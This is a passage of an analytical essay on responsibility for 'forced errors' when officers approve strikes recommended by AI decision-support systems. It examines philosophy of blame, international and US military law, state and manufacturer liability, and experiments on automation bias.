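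One of his examples is a VIP jet that pitched violently during descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seat belts. The pilots had "ignored" a warning light for the pitch controls and had not switched on the seat-belt sign. But the light had been on for four months, the cockpit had no checklist for it, and no manual gave the remedy, which was to slow to below 260 knots. A replacement crew would have had the same aircraft and the same missing instructions.

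This argument is strong for the light but weaker for the seat-belt sign. Dekker says that passengers on such jets hold meetings and move about, and that they often employ the pilot, so the sign can come to seem pointless. That explains why the pilots left it off, but it may not excuse them, since switching on a sign takes no special knowledge and almost no effort.

In *State of science*, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) question the concept of human error. They note that the word "error" comes from the Latin for wandering, and that calling something an error means first judging what the correct path was. They argue that accidents in complex systems come from interactions among people and machines, and can't be attributed to the behaviour of a single component. They accept that research on human error has been useful, but want the field to move on to the failures of whole systems. They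 also worry about the common claim that people cause 50% to 90% of accidents, because organisations use such figures to justify more automation, stricter rules and punishment.

Critics reply that blaming the system can excuse real carelessness. Reason, who did much to popularise the idea of latent conditions, says a no-blame culture is "neither feasible nor desirable". Colleagues usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, are often the people most at risk from them, and lose faith in a disciplinary system that lets everyone off. *No Blame No Gain?* argues for replacing a no-blame culture in medicine with a "responsibility culture". But Reason also rejects the opposite extreme, such as the English judge Lord Denning's 1978 ruling that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure to meet the standard was enough to justify dismissal. Reason objects that everyone makes errors, so every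 pilot would eventually lose their job.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one inquiry both to prevent accidents and to assign blame. Dekker advises investigators that if their explanation still depends on somebody's negligence, they probably haven't finished. This is good advice for prevention, because "he was careless" gives an engineer nothing to fix. But a board that followed it could never find anyone negligent, however careless they had been. Read and colleagues' argument also has an awkward consequence when applied to blame. Designers and commanders are part of the system too, so if no accident can be attributed to one person's conduct, a procurement officer who suppressed a warning about a display is as safe from blame as the operator who misread the display. It is better to complete the explanation first, and then judge each person by what they knew and could have done.

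### Compulsion, ignorance and pressure

Whether someone is to blame is also a moral question, older than the law's standards of fault. Aristotle held that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily, and that an act is involuntary if it results from compulsion or ignorance. Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, applies both ideas to commanders who see a battle only as symbols on a screen.

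For Aristotle, an act is compelled when its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone away. Hew compares this to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces correct Chinese replies by following a rulebook. A commander who responded to symbols by rote, without considering what they stood for, would contribute as little to the decision as the man does to the conversation. Hew argues that if a system makes commanders work this way, they are not moral agents in what they do.

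Hew's test case is the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The captain asked what track 4474 was doing, probably meaning the approaching aircraft, but that number had been reassigned to a different plane, which was descending. At least one crew member seems to have typed in the number and received data for the wrong aircraft. This looks more like ignorance than compulsion, because the crew could still have held fire but had a false belief about what the approaching aircraft was doing. Hew at first expected to show that the ship's control room made people process symbols without understanding, but found this extremely difficult to diagnose because it would require knowing what was in their minds.

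Ignorance fits mistaken attacks better. One of Aristotle's examples is Merope, a queen in Greek legend who took her son for an enemy. Aristotle excused mistakes like this, but not ignorance that people bring on themselves through drink or carelessness. Hew similarly holds commanders answerable for the result if they could have checked that a sensor was working and chose not to, but not if the designers provided no way to check. Hew admits that there is no established procedure for dividing the responsibility among the people who designed, approved and built the system.

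Militaries often explain civilian deaths by pointing to bad apples, who kill civilians deliberately, or to mad apples, who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Kate Devitt (2022) adds "cooked apples", good personnel whom the military has put in an untenable position for making decisions. In Devitt's view, people deserve blame only if they understand the situation, are capable of acting rightly, and are free to choose. "Cooked apples" also include people who suffer psychological harm from their part in killing civilians, even if they made no error, so the label alone does not show that an error was forced.

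Devitt applies the idea of a forced error to the driver of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. A year earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Researchers had known since the 1940s that attention fades during long periods of monitoring, so Uber could have foreseen that a lone driver's mind would wander. If that were all that had happened, her error would have been close to forced. But the driver was on her phone, and Devitt accepts that she could have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road. Because she chose to pick up the phone, Uber's decisions reduce her blame but don't remove it.

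Most pressure in war is strong but falls short of compulsion. Aristotle discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm, and a man whose family a tyrant holds hostage to make him do something shameful. He called such acts "mixed" because the person chooses them at the time, though nobody would choose them for their own sake. He allowed pardon when the pressure was more than human nature could bear, but thought a person should die rather than do certain things.

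Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to approve or reject each recommended target, and approves a strike on a family's house. If the record that would have revealed the mistake took five minutes to open, and the officer had no reason to doubt the recommendation, the officer has an excuse, because the time pressure kept them from knowing the truth. Now suppose the record was one click away, and the officer skipped it because a superior had complained about slow approvals. Here the pressure affected what the officer was willing to do. A reprimand is much less serious than the deaths of a family, so the complaint can reduce the officer's blame but not remove it.

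The hardest case is an officer who knows that 20 seconds is too short to check anything and approves the target anyway. Devitt holds that people with poor or partial information are not blameworthy unless they kept themselves uninformed. That would excuse almost everyone in a war, and it overlooks that killing on information one knows to be poor is a choice. How much the time pressure excuses the officer depends on what was likely to happen if the target was rejected. If a missile seemed to be heading for the ship, firing may have been the right decision on the evidence, and the officer needs no excuse. If the strike could have waited until morning, the officer shares the blame with whoever set the time limit, though an officer who objected to the limit and was overruled deserves more leniency than one who never objected.

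## What the law says about mistaken attacks

No rule of international or American law is called "forced error", though the term has begun to appear in legal writing. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapon systems), quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who uses it for a human error that was "the inevitable result of priors in the overall system". This is stricter than the working definition, which requires only that the error be much more likely. A court would apply several separate doctrines, each with its own standard of fault, rather than decide whether an error was forced in either sense. A person can therefore be guilty under one doctrine but not another.

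To see how they differ, consider again the hypothetical officer who has 20 seconds to approve or reject each target an AI decision-support system recommends. One night the system marks a bakery with flats above it as a rocket workshop, with a match score of 94%, because the building is hot and vans come and go before dawn. The recommendation lapses after 20 seconds, but the property record that would reveal the mistake takes five minutes to open. The officer approves, and the strike kills eight people. The target was not urgent, and the commander had set the 20-second limit only to clear a backlog. Trials before the war had found that about one recommendation in 20 was wrong. The commander had read the results, but the officer had heard only that the system was very accurate.

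### Intent and honest mistake

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people under the Rome Statute, a treaty. The war crimes in Article 8 include intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, such as a working bakery. Under Article 30, the usual mens rea, or guilty state of mind, is intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have read as close to certainty. The person must also know the relevant circumstances, most importantly that the building is civilian.

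Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, discusses a similar case, in which a drone mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle and its operator lets it fire. By his reasoning, the officer meant to hit the building but did not know it was civilian, and so did not intend to attack a civilian object. Article 32 leads to the same result, because a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required mental element. The mistake has to be honest but does not have to be reasonable, although if the belief is absurd, judges may infer that the accused never held it. But an officer who means to kill one civilian and kills another by mistake has still attacked a civilian on purpose.

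The ICC would therefore almost certainly acquit the officer. Article 32 does not distinguish between forced and careless errors, so the court would also have to acquit a lazy officer who had all night to open the record and never did, as long as the belief was genuine.

The result is similar if there really was a rocket workshop on the ground floor but the system failed to detect the families upstairs. Article 8 also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Coco points out that, under a footnote in the court's Elements of Crimes, the attacker must personally have judged the harm excessive. An officer who does not know about the families cannot have made that judgement.

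### Feasible precautions

Separate rules cover the checks that should come before an attack. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Many states take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

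The officer could not carry out a five-minute check in 20 seconds. But Article 57 also covers people who plan attacks, and the commander could have allowed five minutes because the strike could wait. The check was therefore feasible for the armed force, though not for the officer. This doctrine comes closest to the idea of a forced error, because the short deadline excuses the officer and is the strongest evidence against the person who set it.

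The officer could have let the recommendation lapse. Article 52 of the protocol requires attackers who doubt whether a building such as a house is in military use to presume that it is not, so an officer who suspected a mistake and had no time to check would have had to reject the target. This officer had no doubt, because the screen showed a score of 94% without the trial results and gave no reason to question it.

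The US Army divides up these duties in a 2017 supplement on targeting, issued by its chief lawyer. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* (Meier and Hill, 2018) explains that the supplement pairs each targeting duty with a duty to assess information, such as taking reasonable steps to identify an object as a lawful target. A duty applies only to people with the authority to exercise the judgement it involves. The duty to take feasible precautions generally falls on those who can allocate weapons and intelligence resources or decide how much risk is acceptable. The officer in the bakery case does not control the deadline or the database, and so might not owe that duty, but would still have to take reasonable steps to identify the target in the time available.

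Failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under Article 8 of the Rome Statute. Even a clear breach of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I therefore leads to a claim against the state or a case under the armed force's own law, rather than a trial at the International Criminal Court.

### Errors of judgement and dereliction in US military law

American military prosecutors generally charge ordinary offences under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, such as murder, manslaughter or dereliction of duty. A soldier who kills in battle has a defence to these charges if the killing complied with the law of war. Meier and Hill, two Army lawyers writing in a personal capacity, explain that soldiers lose this defence if they knowingly break the law of war or are plainly incompetent.

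A mistake about the target does not excuse people who had no legal protection for the attack in the first place. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) describe how a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. The missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft, but the court held that they still intended to destroy an aircraft and kill the people on board. A soldier who made the same mistake in a lawful military operation would probably have had a defence.

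American law allows soldiers considerable room for error. Meier and Hill trace the principle to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he mistakenly believed Russian forces were pursuing him. A tribunal at Nuremberg found that he might have made an error of judgement but had committed no crime in doing so. According to Meier and Hill, under the 2017 supplement a prosecutor who cannot prove that a soldier meant to break the law must show culpable negligence, along with either plain incompetence or an abuse of discretion. The court must judge the soldier by how conditions appeared at the time. Meier and Hill expect such prosecutions to be extremely rare.

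But soldiers cannot always rely on ignorance they brought on themselves. In the trial of Rendulic and other generals, the judges held that the generals could not plead ignorance of reports sent to their headquarters, because reading them was part of the job. Meier and Hill apply the same reasoning to an officer who skips a required check of the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital at Kunduz that was on the list, but the list was not in the aircraft's computer. Investigators did not address whether anyone had a duty to check it by hand.

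Fewer mistakes count as a defence under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out the rules for American military trials, than under the Rome Statute. An honest mistake is a defence to an offence that requires specific intent or knowledge of a particular fact, but if the offence requires only general intent, the mistake must also be reasonable. A careless mistake is no defence to an offence of negligence, such as the milder form of dereliction of duty, which requires a prosecutor to show only that the accused knew or should have known of a duty and failed to take ordinary care in performing it.

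The manual also has an exception for ineptitude, which resembles a forced error in some ways. Its example is a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still fails to qualify. The recruit is not derelict, because the failure did not come from a lack of will or care. But the exception covers a lack of ability, and a capable officer with a misleading screen does not fit it easily. That officer would have to argue that a reasonably careful person would also have approved the target, which is much the same as passing the substitution test.

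In the bakery case, the officer is probably not derelict if the only duty was to look at the screen and decide. But if the unit's written procedure required officers to open the property record, and the commander's deadline made this impossible, the officer has formally broken a rule 40 times a night. A prosecutor could say that the officer should have rejected every target, and the officer could reply that the commander knew how fast the approvals were coming in. The reply should succeed, but only if the defence can prove what the commander knew, which may depend on whether anyone kept the logs.

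### Automation bias and guilt

Automation bias usually negates recklessness as well as intent. A commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain that a result will happen but accepts the possibility. Coco argues that an operator who fully trusts the machine does not see the risk of error and so cannot have accepted it. Such an operator is reckless only if the court counts risks that the operator never noticed.

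A person can be negligent without noticing the risk. Automation bias may itself make an operator negligent, if a reasonable operator would have been more suspicious. But if most trained operators would have trusted the same screen, it is hard to say that this one acted unreasonably. Evidence about how peers behave is therefore much more useful in a negligence trial than at the ICC, where the only issue is what the accused believed.

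Under these rules, an officer who never doubts the machine has a better defence to a charge of recklessness than one who suspects it may be wrong and approves the strike anyway, even though the second officer was paying more attention. An armed force that tells its operators the system's error rate also makes them easier to convict. This does not justify withholding the error rate, since a warning may prevent a mistaken strike, but it gives a cautious legal department a motive to keep training slides vague.

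Coco discusses Tim McFarland's proposal to treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they realise that something is very probably true and avoid confirming it so that they can deny knowing. The ICC has not adopted this reading in any judgment. Coco thinks that even if it did, the prosecutor might be unable to prove that the officer intended to target civilians. The proposal also would not cover the bakery officer, who had no idea that the building was probably civilian.

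Coco also suggests that lawmakers consider a new offence of negligence, or even of strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. The threat of punishment might make operators more careful, and some early experiments found that accountability reduced automation bias, though researchers disagree about this. Such an offence could work where an operator has the time and information to check. Where the error is forced, it would mainly punish operators for missing mistakes they could not have caught. A negligence offence would therefore need a defence for operators who had no practical way to discover the mistake.

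### The dispute over recklessness

If recklessness is enough for a war crime, some attacks that armed forces call mistakes are crimes. Hathaway and Khan argue that, outside the Rome Statute, recklessness is enough for several serious war crimes. They rely first on the ICRC, which has held for decades that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones. They also cite the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which adopted this reading in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, and repeated it in later cases. The Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted a similar standard for some forms of liability.

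The drafters of the Rome Statute considered recklessness and left it out. Hathaway and Khan think this reflects the ICC's role, which is to deal with only the gravest crimes, and only when national courts fail to act. Article 10 of the Statute also preserves other rules of international law. The former war crimes prosecutor Alex Whiting wrote on Just Security that states could prosecute on a theory of recklessness, and that the American military could charge offences requiring only culpable negligence.

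Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, had already disputed the legal basis for this view. Cox, a former US Army lawyer, accepts that recklessness can suffice, but "only in specific, limited conditions". He points out that the ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, supports its general rule with a single ICTY case, which concerned the abuse of prisoners in a camp. The Galić judges in turn relied on an ICRC commentary, so much of the apparent agreement comes from the ICRC. Cox also objects that court judgments do not make customary law and are only secondary evidence of what states have accepted. He argues that, on the broad view, many accidents would count among the most serious violations of international law, and any capable state could prosecute them.

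Hathaway and Khan, writing later, cite many more cases, which answers the complaint that the rule is based on only one. But several of the added cases concern people who helped with crimes or ordered them, rather than people who mistook a target. The Galić case is more relevant, but Galić's forces shelled and sniped at a besieged city for many months, which is very unlike attacking one misidentified building. For doubtful cases, the Galić judges also required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. A similar test would probably clear the bakery officer, because a reasonable person could have believed what the screen showed.

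The law allows attackers to kill some civilians incidentally, provided the harm is not excessive. Jens David Ohlin, in *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016), feared that if "intentionally" attacking civilians included doing so recklessly, every attacker who foresaw incidental deaths would be guilty. He would prefer a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that incidental harm is a separate issue, and they seem to be right. A court could require recklessness about what the target is, rather than about whether civilians nearby will die. An attacker who has good reason to think a building is a weapons store is not reckless about the target, even if the attack will also kill a neighbour.

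The dispute matters less for the officer than for the commander, who knew that one recommendation in 20 was wrong. Even if the officer had known this, any single approval would have carried only a 5% risk of error. Over 40 approvals in a shift, the officer would have expected two errors, and the chance of at least one would have been about 87% if the errors were independent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A commander whose unit approves 1,000 targets a month would expect about 50 errors. The commander can be practically certain that some of the buildings will be wrong targets, without knowing which ones.

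That alone doesn't make the commander reckless, because every commander knows that some attacks will hit the wrong target. Hathaway and Khan describe recklessness as a conscious and unjustifiable disregard of a known or obvious risk. The commander would struggle to justify the risk here, because a five-minute check would have prevented many of the errors and the only reason for the 20-second limit was a backlog. If recklessness is enough, a prosecutor has a serious case against the commander, but on Cox's narrower view, the case might fail at the start.

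*"Mistakes" in War* ends with reforms proposed by Hathaway. Khan, as a journalist, took no part in them. Hathaway wants American guidance to make clear that soldiers can be criminally liable for reckless attacks, and complains that the Department of Defense's 1,206-page Law of War Manual never directly addresses intent. The gap in guidance may be narrower than she suggests, because Meier and Hill read the Army's 2017 supplement as accepting that culpable negligence can lead even to a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions. But that supplement is for lawyers and does not reach everyone who approves a target.

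Hathaway's other proposals concern the system. Unless there is immediate danger, more people should look at a target before a strike. Armed forces should limit strikes based only on patterns of behaviour, and appoint a "red team" to look for evidence against each proposed target. Staff who repeatedly underestimate civilian casualties should have to answer for it. In the bakery case, more people looking at the same screen would have added little, but a red team with access to property records would have had a good chance of finding the bakery.

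Hathaway does not expect more prosecutions of individuals to reduce errors that come from faulty systems. She distinguishes individual recklessness from systemic mistakes, where no single decision is reckless but a predictable pattern of errors continues because nobody is responsible for correcting it. She calls the failure to learn from such a pattern itself reckless. That criticism can apply to an institution, but a criminal court needs a person who was aware of the pattern. If the reports are spread across six offices, there may be no such person, so she puts more weight on the duties of states.

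### Commanders, weapons reviewers and states

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so it is easier to prove against a commander than intent is against an operator. But Article 28 applies only if the subordinates committed a crime, and Coco doubts that this condition is met when operators lack the required mental element. The bakery officer made an honest mistake and committed no crime under the Statute, so the commander is not liable under Article 28, even if the commander created the conditions that excuse the officer.

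Coco discusses a way around this proposed by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who would treat a "crime" in this context as a prohibited act, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. Coco finds the idea attractive but notes that courts have not adopted it. Under Article 25, a person can also commit a crime through someone else who is innocent. A commander who knew that the building was a bakery and told the officer it was a rocket workshop would be guilty under this rule. The rule does not cover the commander in this case, who did not know it was a bakery and wanted the system to be right.

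The lawyers and engineers who examined the system before the war have different duties. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States can argue over whether this covers software that recommends targets but does not fire. Even a careful review could have missed the danger in the bakery case, because the commander introduced the 20-second limit later. Reviewers who assumed that officers would have five minutes per target might reasonably have approved the system. A review would have to cover the pace of work as well as the software, and someone would have to repeat it when the pace changed.

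Reviewers would also need to know how many errors are too many, but Bo points out that nobody has agreed on the error rate at which an autonomous weapon becomes inherently indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful. The error rate in a trial may also be a poor guide to the rate in a war, because it depends on the trial's data sample. If the trials included few bakeries, one in 20 could be far too low an estimate for a district full of them.

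A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of anything. Its soldiers' acts count as its own, and it is responsible if those acts breach its obligations. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party that violates the rules during a conflict must pay compensation where the case demands it. Whether a state breaks the ban on attacking civilians when its soldiers make a reasonable mistake is debatable. In the bakery case, it is easier to argue that the state breached its duty to take precautions, because the force could have waited and checked, and the state can't use a deadline set by its own commander as an excuse.

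Hathaway and Khan find a further duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the conventions. They argue that a state may breach this duty by failing to correct a predictable and preventable pattern of mistakes. The case for a breach would rest mainly on evidence of many small errors, which is hard to use against any one person.

The families of the dead can seldom enforce any of these rules. International claims are usually brought by one state against another, a state generally has immunity in the courts of other countries, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form. Iran brought a case there over Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The two states settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims'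 families without admitting legal responsibility. Many victims of mistaken strikes have no government willing to pursue a claim for years as Iran did, particularly when their own government is an ally of the attacker.

### Proposals for closing the gap

Bo wants the law to hold people accountable for errors of the whole human-machine system, instead of treating human and machine errors as competing. She was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that human soldiers already make mistakes that nobody answers for, and that autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen this accountability gap. Bo objects that the two kinds of error are hard to separate, because the choices of programmers and the people who label training data shape what a system recommends, which then shapes what an officer decides. She warns that courts may repeat what happened after some aircraft accidents, when the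 pilot took the blame even though automation had taken over much of the control.

Her approach fits the bakery case well, because it would direct attention to whoever trained the system to treat heat and early deliveries as signs of a rocket workshop, and whoever decided to show a score without the error rate. She expects criminal law to shift its focus from deliberate attacks to failures of supervision, with guilt depending more on which risks a person could foresee. But she mostly identifies what courts would have to rethink, and doesn't say how they should divide responsibility for one strike. A criminal court can only convict particular people. If 30 people each made a small and reasonable contribution, a description of the whole system will explain the deaths without showing that any of them is guilty.

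In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate", so that the people in charge of it would have duties like those of a commander towards troops. "Training" the subordinate would mean designing and testing the software properly, and supervising it would mean monitoring its recommendations and stopping it when necessary. Humans would be punished, since software cannot be guilty. Developers, procurement officers and operators would all count as commanders and be held to the "should have known" standard.

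This would cover the commander in the bakery case, who knew the error rate and left too little time to catch the errors. But as Coco points out, Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate, and software has no state of mind with which to commit one. Scharf and Bazzy say that judges could adapt the existing doctrine without new rules. However, treating software as a subordinate looks very much like extending the definition of a crime by analogy, which Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids.

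The proposal could also make things worse for the officer. Under Article 30 the officer's honest mistake is a complete defence, but under the proposal the officer would be tried as the "commander" of a digital subordinate, over what they should have known. A court might decide that anyone using such a system should know that it makes errors, and convict the person with the least power to prevent them. To avoid creating a new moral crumple zone, the court would have to give real weight to how little effective control an officer has with 20 seconds and a single score to go on.

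Under Scharf and Bazzy's other idea, the "digital co-perpetrator", people who knowingly rely on a risky AI system would be accessories to the war crimes that result. They draw on the ICC's conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped to arm and organise an attack on the village of Bogoro. But Katanga helped a group that he knew meant to attack civilians. Nobody in the bakery case meant to attack civilians, so there is no criminal group for the commander or the developer to help. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest that the Rome Statute leaves room for a lower form of intent in which a person accepts a known risk. Hathaway and Khan, who generally favour liability for recklessness, report that ICC appeal judges have rejected this reading.

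Scharf and Bazzy themselves oppose strict liability, because international criminal law has traditionally required moral fault for its most serious crimes. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) avoids that objection by relying on tort, a civil wrong usually remedied with money, instead of criminal guilt. Crootof observes that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody is criminally liable. She proposes that states be liable for serious violations of international humanitarian law involving such weapons. In a 2022 article, she extends the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, whether or not the attack was lawful.

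The later version would cover the bakery, where a human approved the strike and the weapon was not autonomous. The families would receive compensation without having to prove what anyone knew or whether the error was forced. The state would also have a financial reason to fix the system, since hitting 50 wrong buildings a month would become expensive. But a government could pay and carry on as before, and nobody would have to explain in court why the limit was 20 seconds, so war torts would work better alongside an investigation than in place of one. The main obstacle is that the states with the most to pay would have to agree to the scheme.

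### Why manufacturers are seldom liable

People injured by a dangerously designed civilian product can often sue the manufacturer. American courts have made it very difficult to sue over military equipment. The leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot who survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000.

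The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The Court reasoned that the government has to balance safety against combat performance, and that contractors facing lawsuits over those choices would pass the cost back to the government. It sent the case back to the appeals court to check whether the manufacturer had met the conditions.

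The third condition gives manufacturers a reason to disclose known dangers. In the bakery case, the manufacturer would be in a strong position if it had shared the trial results. The first condition could be harder to meet for AI. An armed force may specify that a system must find rocket workshops with a certain accuracy, but no official approves the internal rule by which a trained model connects hot buildings with rockets. A court might find the specification too imprecise to cover the feature that caused the error.

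*Koohi v. United States* (1992) would be a further obstacle for the families of the dead. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis combat system on the *Vincennes*. A federal appeals court in California dismissed both claims. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not for harm arising from combatant activities in time of war. The court held that this exception applied even though Congress had not declared war, and even if the crew had been careless. It reasoned that Congress did not want soldiers to hold back in battle for fear of lawsuits.

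The claim against the companies failed for a related reason. The court held that the exception meant nobody owed a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directed force, and that allowing a lawsuit over the weapon's design would have reimposed that duty. The exception applied even though the passengers were civilians whom the crew had mistaken for an attacker. Under *Koohi*, then, a claim against the designer fails even if a defective display caused the mistake, although evidence that a design forced an error ought to implicate the designer.

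Lawyers still dispute how far this protection extends. In November 2025 the Supreme Court heard arguments in *Hencely v. Fluor*. An American soldier injured by a suicide bomber at a base in Afghanistan had sued a contractor, alleging that it failed to supervise the bomber, who worked at the base. The bakery families' claim would be closer to *Koohi*, because the manufacturers in that case had supplied a weapon that the Navy chose to fire, whereas *Hencely* concerned the contractor's own conduct.

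An armed force can also seek a remedy under its contract with the manufacturer. But it has a weak complaint about a wrong recommendation if it accepted the system after reading that one in 20 was wrong. The contract also would not give the victims' families any money.

### The bakery case under each doctrine

The likely results differ by person as well as by doctrine:

| Who | Doctrine | Likely result |
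|---|---|---|
| Officer | Rome Statute | Not guilty, because the mistake was honest |
| Officer | Customary war crime of recklessness | Not guilty, because the officer did not know of the risk |
| Officer | US dereliction of duty | Not guilty, unless the officer neglected a check that was possible |
| Commander | Command responsibility | Not guilty, because the officer committed no crime |
| Commander | Customary war crime of recklessness | Arguable, because the commander knew the error rate and had no good reason for the deadline |
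| Commander | US dereliction of duty | Possible, if the deadline was negligent |
| State | Duty to take precautions | Probably in breach, but the families can seldom enforce the duty |
| Manufacturer | American tort law | Not liable to the families if a court follows *Koohi* |

Small changes in the facts can change who is liable and for what. If the property record had been one click away, the officer would still probably be innocent under the ICC's rules but could be guilty of dereliction of duty. If the officer had recognised the bakery and approved the strike anyway, the officer would have committed a war crime, and a commander who should have known about it could also be liable under Article 28.

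The case against the commander and the state depends on the fact that the attack could have waited and that the commander had read the trial results. Suppose instead that the system had warned of a rocket launch within a minute, and that the procurement office had never shared the results. The 20-second limit would have been reasonable, so the state might not have breached its duty to take precautions, and the commander would not have known about the risk. The procurement officer knew the error rate but did not choose targets or set the pace. Unless a court found that someone had a duty to pass the results on, nobody would be held responsible for the eight deaths, even though the trials had predicted that about one target in 20 would be wrong.

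## Experiments on people who supervise automated advice

Researchers can test whether a machine's advice changes how often people err by giving similar people the same task with and without the advice, or with good and bad advice, and counting the errors. Much of this research concerns automation bias (following a machine despite contrary evidence) and complacency (monitoring a machine too little because it usually works). Researchers also study algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

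### Missed events and wrong instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button as they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

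The flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. In this research, an error of omission means missing an event because the aid gave no alert, and an error of commission means following a wrong instruction. Reliability analysts use both terms more broadly.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. By the excess-share formula used earlier for the two displays, about 93% of the misses with the aid were beyond those expected without it. Errors of commission were even more common. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

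Even so, the aid raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. Students with the aid made about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events where it worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having if all mistakes were equally serious. If a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the other 88, the students would have done better without it.

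These errors meet the first part of the definition of a forced error because the aid made them much more likely, and they meet the second part for any designer who knew of the research. But unlike the bakery officer, whose evidence was five minutes away, the students had the correct reading on the same screen and knew they could rely on it, so they had a fair chance of avoiding each error.

In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and others were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half of these one- and two-person crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member made a detectable difference. Only the lesson about the two kinds of error helped. It reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out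 of six, from 3.84 among crews told only that they could check, but did not reduce errors of omission. The experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from a second person, but it gives little support to the idea that two people at one screen will catch what one person misses.

### Why people stop checking

Students in the first experiment followed the aid too readily even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

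Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained both complacency and automation bias largely in terms of attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Students who had the aid in Skitka's experiment were no better at following the target than those without it and found the work just as hard, so the aid did not free up much attention.

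Monitoring also gets worse when failures are rare. In a 2016 review of earlier studies, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations has had little practice at spotting a wrong one. A more accurate system may still be safer overall. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and its operator catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of its recommendations are uncaught errors. If a better system is wrong 0.5% of the time and its operator catches only 20% of the errors, the figure falls to 0.4%. But the better system's operator is a much weaker safeguard, and an armed force that counts on that safeguard to justify riskier strikes will get less protection than it expects.

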